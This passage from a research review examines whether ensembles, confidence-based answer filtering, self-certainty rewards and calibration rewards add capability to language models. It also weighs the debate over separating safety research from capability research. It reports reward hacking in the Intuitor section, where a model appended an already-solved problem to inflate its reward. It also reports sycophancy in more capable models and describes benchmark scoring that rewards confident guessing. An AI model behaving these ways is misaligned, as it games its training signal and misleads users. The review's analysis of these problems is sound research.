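Most of the experiments so far used image classifiers. Language models learn from unlabelled text, answer questions by writing up to thousands of tokens, and often go through a second round of training that rewards good answers. Developers can use ensembles or a model's confidence at each stage, and much recent research does so to raise accuracy.

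### Ensembles when text is scarce

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, expect text to become scarcer relative to compute, citing estimates that each year web text grows by 3% and pre-training compute quadruples. To simulate this shortage, they trained every model on the same 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. They measured log loss per token on held-out text.

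With standard settings, extra compute soon stopped helping. Loss went up when a model repeated the text too often, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. A much stronger weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), up to 30 times the usual value, fixed this. Loss then fell smoothly with the number of parameters $N$, in billions:

$$\hat{L}(N)=\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}+3.43$$

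By this formula, no single model trained this way would get below 3.43, however large.

For the ensembles, Kim and colleagues trained $K$ models on the same text from different starting weights, with the text in a different order for each. They averaged log-probabilities, whereas the original deep ensembles averaged probabilities. The ensemble gives token $v$ the probability

$$p(v)=\frac1Z\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_k(v)^{1/K}$$

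where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If two models give the next word "dog" 90% and 50%, with the rest on "cat", this average gives "dog" 75%, compared with 70% for an ordinary average.

This kind of averaging has its own guarantee. If $y$ is the true next token, the ensemble's loss is

$$-\log p(y)=-\frac1K\sum_{k}\log p_k(y)+\log Z$$

A geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean, so $Z$ is at most 1 and $\log Z$ is never positive. The ensemble's loss is therefore never higher than its members' average loss. If "dog" is the right word, the two models have an average loss of 0.40 and their ensemble has a loss of 0.29. But the ensemble isn't guaranteed to match or beat one larger model, and comparing them takes an experiment.

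| Recipe | Best loss with 200 million tokens |
|---|---|
| One model, standard settings | 3.75 |
| One model of unlimited size, strong weight decay | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

All the figures except the first are extrapolations, but a trained ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did beat 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model. That estimate varied by at most 0.02 when Kim and colleagues repeated the fit with other random starts. Abe and colleagues could match their image ensembles with a wider network, but here a single model trained with the same recipe is unlikely to match the ensemble at any size. The strong claim therefore fails even when the single model has unlimited compute.

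Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. Ensembling accounts for only part of this gain, since better weight decay alone gives a factor of 2.29. Without extrapolating model size or ensemble size, they put the gain at 3.75 times the text for their best ensemble and 2.09 times for their best single model. That ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models averaged 64.4% on three multiple-choice tests, compared with 60.7% for one model of that size.

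Large ensembles worked best when their members were trained with settings that made each model worse on its own. Compared with the best settings for a single model, these used twice as many passes through the text and half the weight decay, which raised the loss of a single 300-million-parameter model from 3.57 to 3.71. Kim and colleagues borrow an explanation from Allen-Zhu and Li, who proposed that one network tends to learn only one of several features that would each be enough to classify an example, and that separately trained networks learn different ones. An early experiment fits this explanation, since ten models trained jointly as one system had a loss only 0.02 lower than a single model's.

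The paper reports no calibration or anomaly-detection results, so it provides no evidence for or against the weak claim. Its experiments also use far less text than the trillions of tokens on which developers now train large models, although the fitted trends suggest that the advantage would persist with more text.

### Distilling the ensemble into one model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. To avoid this extra compute at inference, Kim and colleagues had the eight models generate text and then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of real and generated text. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's gain.

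Much of that gain didn't require an ensemble. When a single 300-million-parameter model generated the text, the new model's loss reached 3.43, about two thirds of the way from 3.57 to 3.36. Mixing in real text was essential. In a separate test with equal amounts of training, a student trained only on generated text had a loss of 4.07, worse than its teacher's 3.71, while one trained on both real and generated text reached 3.44. Allen-Zhu and Li interpret this kind of self-distillation as a hidden ensemble of the teacher and the freshly initialised student.

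Distillation moves the extra computation from use to training. The student of the eight-model ensemble trained on 33.4 billion tokens, counting repeats, which is about 160 times the original supply of real text. The developer also has to train the eight teachers. Users then get most of the ensemble's benefit while running only one small model.

Kim and colleagues also tried ensembles on an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, which they trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 30.6% with the original settings, 35.8% with smaller batches and repeated text, and 40.6% with an ensemble of eight models trained the second way. One model trained with the original settings on 73 billion tokens reached 39.2%. Kim and colleagues describe the ensemble's result as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but a little over half of the ten-point rise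 came from smaller batches and repeated text, and the 73-billion-token model was trained without them.

### Averaging weights

A cheaper alternative to averaging predictions is to average the weights of several networks, which leaves only one network to run:

$$\bar\theta=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k$$

Averaging weights can fail even if the networks behave identically. Suppose one network's first unit responds to ears and its second to whiskers, while another network has these units in the opposite order. Averaging the weights mixes ears with whiskers in both units, so the resulting network may recognise neither. The method works best when the networks start from the same trained model and stay close to it.

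Weight averaging is older than deep ensembles. In 1992, Polyak and Juditsky analysed averaging over the successive steps of one training run. Izmailov and colleagues applied it to deep networks in 2018 as stochastic weight averaging, which uses little compute to approximate an ensemble of networks taken from different points in one run. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues made what they called a "model soup" by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned copies of one model, to raise accuracy without making the model slower to run.

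When Kim and colleagues averaged the weights of two models trained from scratch, accuracy on the three multiple-choice tests fell to 35.4%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. When they instead continued training from Llama, so that all the copies had the same starting point, weight averaging slightly outperformed the ensemble. Developers who adapt an existing model may therefore get an ensemble's accuracy while running only one model.

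### Filtering answers by confidence

A single language model can also produce something like an ensemble, because random sampling gives a different chain of reasoning each time. In self-consistency, a developer samples many solutions to a problem and takes the most common final answer. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, improve the vote by removing solutions during which the model had low confidence. Their method, DeepConf, requires no training and works as follows:

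1. Sample a set of solutions, for example 512.
2. At each token $i$, calculate a confidence from the $k$ most probable next tokens:
$$C_i=-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$
3. Give each solution a score, such as its average confidence over the last 2,048 tokens.
4. Keep the solutions with the highest scores, for example the top tenth.
5. Let the remaining solutions vote, with each vote weighted by its score.

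The formula looks odd because it averages over the likely tokens without weighting them by their probability. When one token has nearly all the probability, the others are very improbable and raise the average. With $k=2$, an even split gives a confidence of 0.69, and a 98%–2% split gives 1.97.

The table shows some results for open-weight models on mathematics competitions from 2024 and 2025:

| Model and competition | One solution | Majority of 512 | Most confident tenth of 512 |
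|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 80.6% | 85.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 78.0% | 93.3% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

In Fu and colleagues' comparison of 14 model and test combinations, filtering raised accuracy in 11 and lowered it in 3, with an average gain of 2.3 points. Weighting votes by average confidence without filtering never changed accuracy by more than 0.4 points, so almost all the benefit comes from discarding solutions. Filtering lowers accuracy when a model is confident in a wrong answer, as GPT-OSS-120B evidently was on some HMMT problems.

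The 99.9% result deserves some caution because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 97.0% is worth less than one problem. Fu and colleagues averaged over 64 random draws of solutions, which reduces the noise from sampling but not from the choice of problems. DeepSeek-8B's 14-point gain on HMMT amounts to about four problems.

A second version saves compute by stopping unpromising solutions early. It first generates 16 complete solutions to each problem and records each one's lowest confidence over any 2,048-token stretch. It sets a threshold that the best tenth of the 16 stayed above, then stops any new solution whose confidence falls below it. Sampling ends once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote, or at 512 solutions. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this version used 84.7% fewer tokens than majority voting, and its accuracy was 97.9% instead of 97.1%. It still used about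 78 times as many tokens as generating one solution.

DeepConf answers every problem, so its gains, unlike those of selective classification, don't come from withholding answers to difficult ones. It can also beat majority voting with less compute, so it fails the strong claim against an ordinary baseline even though it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Like selective classification, it depends on resolution and doesn't need calibrated confidence. Any research that improves resolution could raise accuracy in the same way, whatever its purpose.

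### Certainty as a reward

Filtering uses a model's confidence after training. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use confidence to train the model itself. They start from GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of solutions to each problem and gives each a reward $u_i$. Solution $i$ then gets the score

$$A_i=\frac{u_i-\text{mean}(u_1,\dots,u_G)}{\text{std}(u_1,\dots,u_G)}$$

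and training makes solutions with positive scores more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Intuitor, the method that Zhao and colleagues introduce, replaces it with self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from an even spread over the vocabulary:

$$u_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,p_t\big)$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the length of the solution, $p_t$ the model's prediction at token $t$ and $U$ the even spread.

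This reward does not use the correct answer, so a model certain that two and two make five would receive the same reward as one equally certain that they make four. The method can raise accuracy only as long as the more confident solutions to a problem are also more often right.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table also includes a version of GRPO that rewards agreement with the group's most common answer. The first two tests cover mathematics, and the other two cover programming.

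| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Training on certainty worked nearly as well as training on correct answers in mathematics and better in programming. It avoids the need to collect correct answers but saves little compute, since both methods sampled seven solutions per problem and training on certainty made the solutions longer.

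Self-certainty separated the model's right and wrong answers on MATH500 better after training with Intuitor than after training on correctness. But average certainty also rose, and Zhao and colleagues don't report calibration error. A user might therefore be able to rank the answers better but have less reason to trust any stated probability.

A model can also increase this reward without solving problems better. When Zhao and colleagues used a fixed copy of the original model to score certainty, the model in training learned to append an extra, already solved problem to its answer. Its reward rose and its accuracy collapsed after about 100 updates. Updating the scoring model along with the model in training prevented this in their experiments, though other work suggests that the gains may not last. *No Free Lunch* (2025) groups self-certainty with other rewards that push a model to concentrate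 its probability on fewer outputs. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that this research found such rewards at first rival training on correct answers but later push performance below its starting level. They also did little for models already trained to follow instructions.

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) uses certainty more selectively to try to sustain the early gains. It replaces the raw average with binary rewards derived by comparing levels of certainty within a solution and across solutions to the same problem.

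### Gains that depend on the base model

Some of the largest reported gains come from models that scored very low before training. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2% on GSM8K before training with Intuitor and 71.1% afterwards. Zhao and colleagues explain that, before this training, the model struggled with chat-style prompts and often produced repetitive nonsense. Much of the gain must come from learning to respond in the expected form. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports the same problem with two larger Qwen models, whose accuracy drops sharply with the official chat format.

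A more revealing control is to use random rewards, which contain no information. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. An improvement on MATH-500 with a Qwen model is therefore poor evidence that the model learned anything about mathematics from the reward.

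The review describes three competing explanations. GRPO-style training limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and this limit may amplify habits that already help the model, such as reasoning in code. Alternatively, the test problems may have been in the model's training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. A third group of researchers argues that the limit has too little effect to matter and that stronger models from other families also improve.

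*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, from different stages of its original training, on the same stored solutions with the same random rewards. The outcomes differed, which shows that the model being trained matters separately from the solutions it samples. Accidental rewards for good solutions therefore can't be the whole explanation.

These results don't show that Intuitor's gains are spurious. When Zhao and colleagues tried random rewards in their set-up, training collapsed, whereas self-certainty gave stable improvements. They also report gains on Llama and OLMo models, and leaked mathematics problems wouldn't easily explain better programming. But a reward for certainty may work partly by making a model commit to what it already does well. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likens entropy minimisation, a close relative of Intuitor, to training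 on random rewards in this respect. How much capability a certainty reward adds therefore depends heavily on the model and the test.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Training on correctness alone encourages overconfidence, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and add a Brier penalty to the reward. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With $c=1$ for a right answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

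$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 10% confidence scores −0.01.

One might worry that a model would give up accuracy to make its confidence easier to get right. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward doesn't encourage this, and a short calculation shows why. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

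$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The best confidence is $q=p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the best answer is the one most likely to be right, as with the ordinary reward. In theory, the calibration term therefore shouldn't change which answers a perfectly trained model gives.

The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get a perfect score of 0, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would average −0.24. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, had this flaw. Log loss would fail in place of the Brier penalty even with the correctness term, because the 60% answer would average −0.07, still less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

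The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on two kinds of task, mathematics and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the HotpotQA paragraphs to create uncertainty. They then tested each model on the kind of task it was trained on and on several others. Calibration error here means expected calibration error, in percentage points.

| Training task and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
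|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, no training | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |
| Mathematics, no training | 56.1% | 39 | 47.8% | 45 |
| Mathematics, correctness | 72.9% | 26 | 52.5% | 49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 10 | 50.9% | 25 |

Compared with the correctness reward, RLCR changed accuracy by −0.9, +2.3, −0.2 and −1.6 points, which is no consistent gain or loss, but it lowered calibration error by at least 16 points in every case. This is the clearest example in language models of a training method that improves uncertainty estimates and leaves accuracy roughly unchanged. RLCR is 22 points more accurate on HotpotQA than the untrained model, but ordinary reinforcement learning achieves the same gain.

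Explicit reasoning about uncertainty makes responses longer. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model used an average of 249 tokens per question, compared with 92 for the ordinary model. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip that reasoning, it used 113 tokens and its calibration error rose from 3 to 9 points, still well below the ordinary model's 37. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its error only to 34, so most of the improvement comes from RLCR's reward.

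One variant first learned from examples of uncertainty analysis written by a stronger model. After mathematics training, it had the lowest calibration error on the other tasks (18 points), but its accuracy on them fell to 43.8%, below that of the untrained model. Damani and colleagues suspect that the extra stage of learning from examples made it forget some of its earlier abilities. Calibration training can evidently reduce capability when it involves more than a change of reward.

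Better calibration did not always mean a better ranking of answers. On HotpotQA, the ordinary model's average token probability for its answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 72%, slightly above RLCR's 69%, even though this measure had a calibration error of 36 points. On the other tasks, RLCR had the higher AUROC, 68% compared with 60%.

RLCR can still raise accuracy indirectly. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers from the RLCR model and weighted each answer's vote by the model's stated confidence in it. This was more accurate than a plain majority vote, averaged over seven datasets. A developer could train a model with a method that has little effect on its capabilities, then use the model's confidence to get more right answers, as DeepConf does.

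### Scoring that penalises abstention

Developers have less reason to train models to admit uncertainty if the usual tests penalize it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-weight model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attributes such confident falsehoods partly to scoring that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a mistake or "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

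Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly. One abstains on those 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets six right and scores 76, but also gives 24 wrong answers. A leaderboard would rank the second model higher even though both have the same knowledge.

Better training data can't remove every such question. Kalai and colleagues argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect a model fresh from pre-training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can avoid these errors only by declining to answer.

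*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of such benchmarks, because adding a few separate tests for hallucination would leave the main incentive in place. One remedy is to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

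$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p>t$. With $t=0.5$, each mistake costs one point. The cautious model still scores 70, while the guesser drops to 52.

This makes the strong claim harder to test with benchmark accuracy. If a calibration method taught the guessing model to abstain, its accuracy would fall from 76% to 70%, and the method would seem to reduce capability. Requiring the model to answer every question, both before and after calibration, would show whether it can still find the same answers. Without that check, a method that adds capability could also seem to have no effect, because new abstentions would offset the extra right answers.

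### Active learning since the 2022 forecast

In their questionnaire on outlier exposure, Hendrycks and Mazeika identified uncertainty-based active learning as the way their research might advance capabilities. Active learning reduces the number of labels needed, but pre-training on raw text doesn't need labels. Kim and colleagues got more from scarce text by training several models on all of it, without selecting a subset.

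Evidence from image classification supports the forecast's low assessment of active learning. In 2022, Sorscher and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting training images on ImageNet. Most methods that had worked on smaller datasets did poorly, and the best ones needed a label for every image, which active learning is meant to avoid. They also found that keeping hard examples works better when data are plentiful, while keeping easy ones works better when data are scarce, so selecting the examples a model is least certain about is not reliably the best choice. However, these results are from the same year as the forecast and are weak evidence about current language models.

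Reinforcement learning does select examples by uncertainty, though in a different way. In GRPO with a correctness reward, a problem contributes nothing to the main update if the sampled solutions are all right or all wrong, because every reward then equals the average. With seven solutions, a problem the model solves half the time gives a useful signal in 98% of cases, while one it solves 99% of the time gives a useful signal in only 7%. Training therefore concentrates on problems with uncertain outcomes. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards problems whose solutions are all right or all wrong and samples replacements.

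Like active learning, this method favors problems that are still hard for the model. However, it requires correct answers in advance, so it saves compute but not labels. It also estimates uncertainty by counting right answers, without any technique from calibration or anomaly-detection research, so it gives little reason to credit that research with the resulting capability.

The forecast did not cover the use of confidence to choose among a model's own answers. DeepConf uses confidence to decide which solutions to abandon, which votes to count and when to stop sampling. This involves no new training data, so a check for capabilities externalities limited to active learning would miss it.

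## Whether an accuracy gain defeats the claim: arguments and the record of use

Deep ensembles, AugMix and PixMix beat an ordinary baseline on accuracy in at least some experiments, and developers of language models use confidence to get more right answers. People who call uncertainty research capability-neutral can accept these results and still defend some version of their claim by arguing that most of the field is neutral, that a small gain doesn't matter, or that a gain in accuracy is harmless or even good.

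### What the defenders claim

Woodside and Hendrycks defend neutrality separately for each research area. They write that "by default, calibration research leaves capabilities unchanged", since many calibration methods adjust a finished model. They say that most anomaly-detection researchers take a fixed model and try to get a better anomaly score from it, which largely avoids externalities. Other researchers change the model's internal representations, but Woodside and Hendrycks argue that this does little to make models more generally capable.

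They are right about fixed models, because temperature scaling and using the highest logit as the anomaly score do not change any of the model's answers. Their view of changed representations is harder to defend, because Lee and colleagues trained networks from scratch with the loss used in outlier exposure and gained seven points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 when labels were scarce. The claim about calibration is qualified by "by default", so a single counterexample such as AugMix does not refute it.

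Hendrycks and Mazeika, who ask every safety researcher to meet the weak standard and the more cautious to meet the strong one, reply to three objections:

- Some researchers say that they must advance capabilities in order to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of neglected problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for others to make the advances.
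- Some teams say that their good motives justify racing ahead of competitors. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone can reliably keep a large lead, and think the same resources might reduce risk more if spent on safety.
- Some critics fear that safety research will create a false sense of security, so that companies deploy models earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that people should guard against this.

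The last objection applies even to a capability-neutral method. A hospital might start using a scan-reading model only because the model now has an anomaly detector, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed. Capability-neutrality concerns only what a model can do, so a neutral method can still change how widely people use the model.

### Why a literal ratio misleads

Hendrycks and Mazeika speak loosely of improving a safety-capabilities ratio. Taken literally, this ratio would be a method's gain in AUROC divided by its gain in accuracy. The table gives this ratio for three real methods and a hypothetical one.

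| Method | Change in AUROC (points) | Change in accuracy (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixMix on ImageNet | +6.0 | +1.3 | 4.6 |
| Imaginary method | +1.0 | +0.1 | 10 |
| Outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 | +6.5 | −0.2 | −32.5 |
| Mixup on CIFAR-10 | −3.7 | +0.2 | −18.5 |

The imaginary method has a better ratio than PixMix but improves detection only a sixth as much. Outlier exposure improves detection the most and adds no accuracy, yet its ratio ranks last, behind even that of Mixup, which harms detection.

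The ratio is also unstable when the change in accuracy is close to zero. A measured gain of 0.1 points is within sampling error. If the true change were a gain of 0.3 points, the imaginary method's ratio would be 3.3, and if it were a loss of 0.1, the ratio would be −10.

The two gains also have no common unit, so the ratio changes with the scale. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves describe reliability with a logarithmic scale. A success probability of $p$ has

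$$k=-\log_{10}(1-p)$$

One can measure performance in "nines of reliability", where going from 90% to 99% adds one nine, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%. Measuring both of PixMix's gains in nines changes their ratio from 4.6 to 6.3, although the network is the same.

A more sensible score subtracts the accuracy gain $\Delta a$, at some exchange rate $\lambda$, from the safety gain $\Delta s$:

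$$\text{net gain}=\Delta s-\lambda\,\Delta a$$

To test the weak claim, $\lambda$ should be the number of AUROC points that ordinary models gain with each extra point of accuracy. PixMix then beats the imaginary method if $\lambda$ is below about 4.2, and a trend steeper than that can't hold across ImageNet classifiers. Someone who thinks capability gains are dangerous could instead set $\lambda$ to the number of AUROC points they would give up to prevent a one-point gain in accuracy, but that is a value judgement and can't be settled by experiments on classifiers.

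The literal ratio makes sense if researchers will accept only a fixed total rise in accuracy and the gains from different methods add up. Six methods like the imaginary one would then match PixMix's gain in AUROC while raising accuracy by 0.6 points. But gains often overlap when methods correct the same weakness, so combining methods with high ratios doesn't guarantee a good result.

### "The gain is small"

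Hendrycks and Mazeika use this reply themselves. One of their completed questionnaires covers Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games with labels for the morality of the player's actions. The researchers had made a popular software library generate text more efficiently so that the experiments would run in reasonable time. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that this contributes to general capabilities research but call it a minor component of the work. In the questionnaire for adversarial training, they mention that other researchers had used the technique to improve language models, and call this a "one-off improvement with limited potential for further gains".

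PixMix's 1.3-point gain on ImageNet removes about 5.4% of the baseline's errors. If ten methods each removed that share of the remaining errors, together they would remove 43%, a large reduction. In practice, though, the gains from augmentation methods seem to overlap. On CIFAR-100, PixMix and CutMix each lowered clean error by 1.0 point, but combining them lowered it by only 1.4. These differences are uncertain, but they give some reason to think a long series of such methods would not add up to a large advance.

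The reply is less convincing for deep ensembles, since an ensemble of ten networks made 16% fewer mistakes on ImageNet than a single network. It also can't support the strong claim unless the claim's defenders say in advance how large a gain they would call negligible, because someone who sets the limit after seeing the results can classify almost any method as neutral.

### "Ordinary methods already supply the gain"

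In the Jiminy Cricket questionnaire, Hendrycks and Mazeika add that other tools already provided similar speedups, so the marginal impact was low. They leave the box for general goals empty for this reason. The same argument works well for PixMix, because it was no more accurate on ImageNet than Cutout or AutoAugment.

A researcher who uses AutoAugment as the baseline to excuse PixMix's accuracy gain must also use it to measure the safety gain. Against AutoAugment, PixMix keeps most of the lead it had over the plain baseline in robustness but loses most of its lead in anomaly detection.

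The reply fails where no ordinary method provides the same gain. Kim and colleagues trained language models on a fixed supply of text and estimated that an ensemble could beat a single model of any size trained with the same recipe. The ordinary method also needs to have existed when the new one appeared. If it were enough that someone would have found a similar method later, the same excuse would cover most capability research.

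### "A method that costs no accuracy is more likely to be used"

Adversarial training shows how a loss of accuracy can discourage people from using a safety method. Hendrycks and Mazeika report that most real-world image classifiers don't use it because it lowers clean accuracy, makes training considerably more expensive and is harder to implement. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an essay aimed partly at capability researchers, goes further and presents projects that advance both safety and capability as an opportunity. It also describes the incentives individuals and organisations have to pursue them.

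A method with a smaller gain can raise average performance more if more developers use it. If a method raises AUROC by 12 points but only one developer in ten accepts its drawbacks, the average gain across all developers is 1.2 points. If another method adds six points and half of all developers use it, the average gain is 3 points.

This is a good reason to avoid a loss of accuracy, but it doesn't require a gain. Extra accuracy might persuade more developers to adopt a method, but those who adopt it for accuracy may not choose its safest version. A developer who picked a version of PixMix by its clean error on CIFAR-100 would choose the one that mixes in natural photographs, which has an AUROC of 86.2%, compared with 89.3% for the default. That is still far above the 77.7% from ordinary training, so developers who care only about accuracy can end up with much better detectors. The accuracy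 gain therefore counts against the strong claim but may increase the method's total benefit to safety.

### "Greater accuracy is itself safer"

A scan reader that misses fewer tumours is safer for patients. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that greater intelligence can harm safety as well as help it.

Ren and colleagues found both effects in chat models from 2024 and earlier. More capable models scored higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions (correlation 81.2%). But they also had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. On a benchmark that gives higher scores for less hazardous knowledge, the correlation with capability was −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity. More capable models were also more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer.

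These findings have little bearing on a network that only reads scans, because it learns nothing about weapons when its accuracy improves. The reply is therefore convincing for narrow classifiers. The concern about general capability arises if a technique that improves the scan reader would also improve models with a wide range of abilities.

Anyone who gives this reply is no longer claiming that the research leaves capability unchanged, but that it improves capability in a good way. On that view, ordinary work on accuracy would also count as safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika think plenty of people already work on general capabilities, so an extra safety researcher can probably do more good on problems that greater accuracy won't solve. Anomaly detection seems to be one of these, since Woodside and Hendrycks write that extrapolating accuracy to 100% "does not come close" to solving it,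 even in simple settings.

### Critics of the distinction

Some critics reject the distinction between safety and capability research. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people often define an aligned system as one that does what its programmer intends. Programmers intend their chess program to win, so by that definition a program that wins more often is both better aligned and more capable. The post cites a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues at OpenAI to make AI systems safer by having them debate each other, a method that also improved accuracy in classifying images.

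This is a fair objection to a broad word such as "alignment", but it applies less to calibration. Accuracy and calibration error have separate definitions, and temperature scaling changes calibration error without changing accuracy. Researchers may disagree about whether to call AugMix a safety method and still agree on how much it changed each measure.

Richard Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems well but describe research badly. He gives three reasons:

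1. Researchers can rarely predict the effects of important work. Training on human feedback made language models more obedient but also better at carrying out tasks. Techniques for catching a model's mistakes may also help developers produce training data.
2. People who work on alignment disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how AI could cause a disaster.
3. Most machine-learning research improves performance on a narrow task and is unlikely to generalise. Ngo calls this applications research, and counts it as neither alignment nor capabilities research.

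The third point matters most here. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat ImageNet accuracy as a correlate of general capability, but under Ngo's scheme much of the work on image classifiers would probably be applications research. PixMix's accuracy gain would then hardly count against neutrality. But its safety gain would also matter less, because it comes from the same narrow classifiers. A method's effect on general models depends on whether it carries over to them. Ensembles have carried over to language models, while mixing fractals into photographs has no obvious counterpart in text.

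Ngo would classify research by its approach instead of its effects. He asks whether researchers study average or worst-case behaviour, and whether they do engineering, study behaviour or study a model's internal cognition. He puts scaling up models at the capabilities end and agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goal-directed systems are, at the alignment end. Anomaly detection fits the worst-case side fairly well because it deals with rare inputs. But classifying a method this way can't show that it is neutral, because researchers who care only about rare failures can still invent something that raises average accuracy, as happened with AugMix.

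A reviewer of Ngo's post would replace "worst-case" with "robust", partly because it isn't clear which distribution one is averaging over. The same doubt applies to anomaly detection, where an average AUROC depends on which anomalies the researchers chose. A method aimed at rare inputs can therefore score well mainly because of easy ones. PixMix's average for scene classifiers, for example, rose mostly because of gains on random noise and computer-generated blobs.

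Other writers suspect that personal motives affect the debate. TW123, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks people often argue about alignment and capabilities when they really want to know whether someone is a good person for doing a piece of research. *Project Proposal*, which calls for a systematic study of the trade-off between safety and capability, warns that researchers may judge their work harmless because they want to continue it. Ren and colleagues complain that work often gets a safety label because of who wrote it. These concerns are a good reason to set the threshold for neutrality before running the experiment, though they don't show that any particular claim of neutrality is false.

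### Objections to the correlation method

Ren and colleagues propose settling such disputes by measuring how safety benchmarks correlate with capability. Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the forum post that accompanied their paper, raised two objections to this method.

One reader asked why the paper mentions the slope of the trend as well as the correlation. For a straight line through the data, the two are related by

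$$b=r\,\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_a}$$

where $b$ is the slope, $r$ the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, and $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_a$ the spread of the safety and capability scores. If the models' safety scores barely vary, even a perfect correlation leaves a slope too shallow to explain a large safety gain. One of the paper's authors replied that the team hadn't thought closely about slopes, and agreed that the variation in scores is a more natural way to make the point.

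In another comment on the post, shash42 objected that the correlations reflect how AI has developed so far and may reflect little about the benchmarks themselves. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers have had more safety techniques to apply, so safety and capability would rise together even if neither caused the other. Developers could also reverse the correlation for weapons knowledge by removing it from their most capable models, and a researcher could lower a correlation by choosing which models to include.

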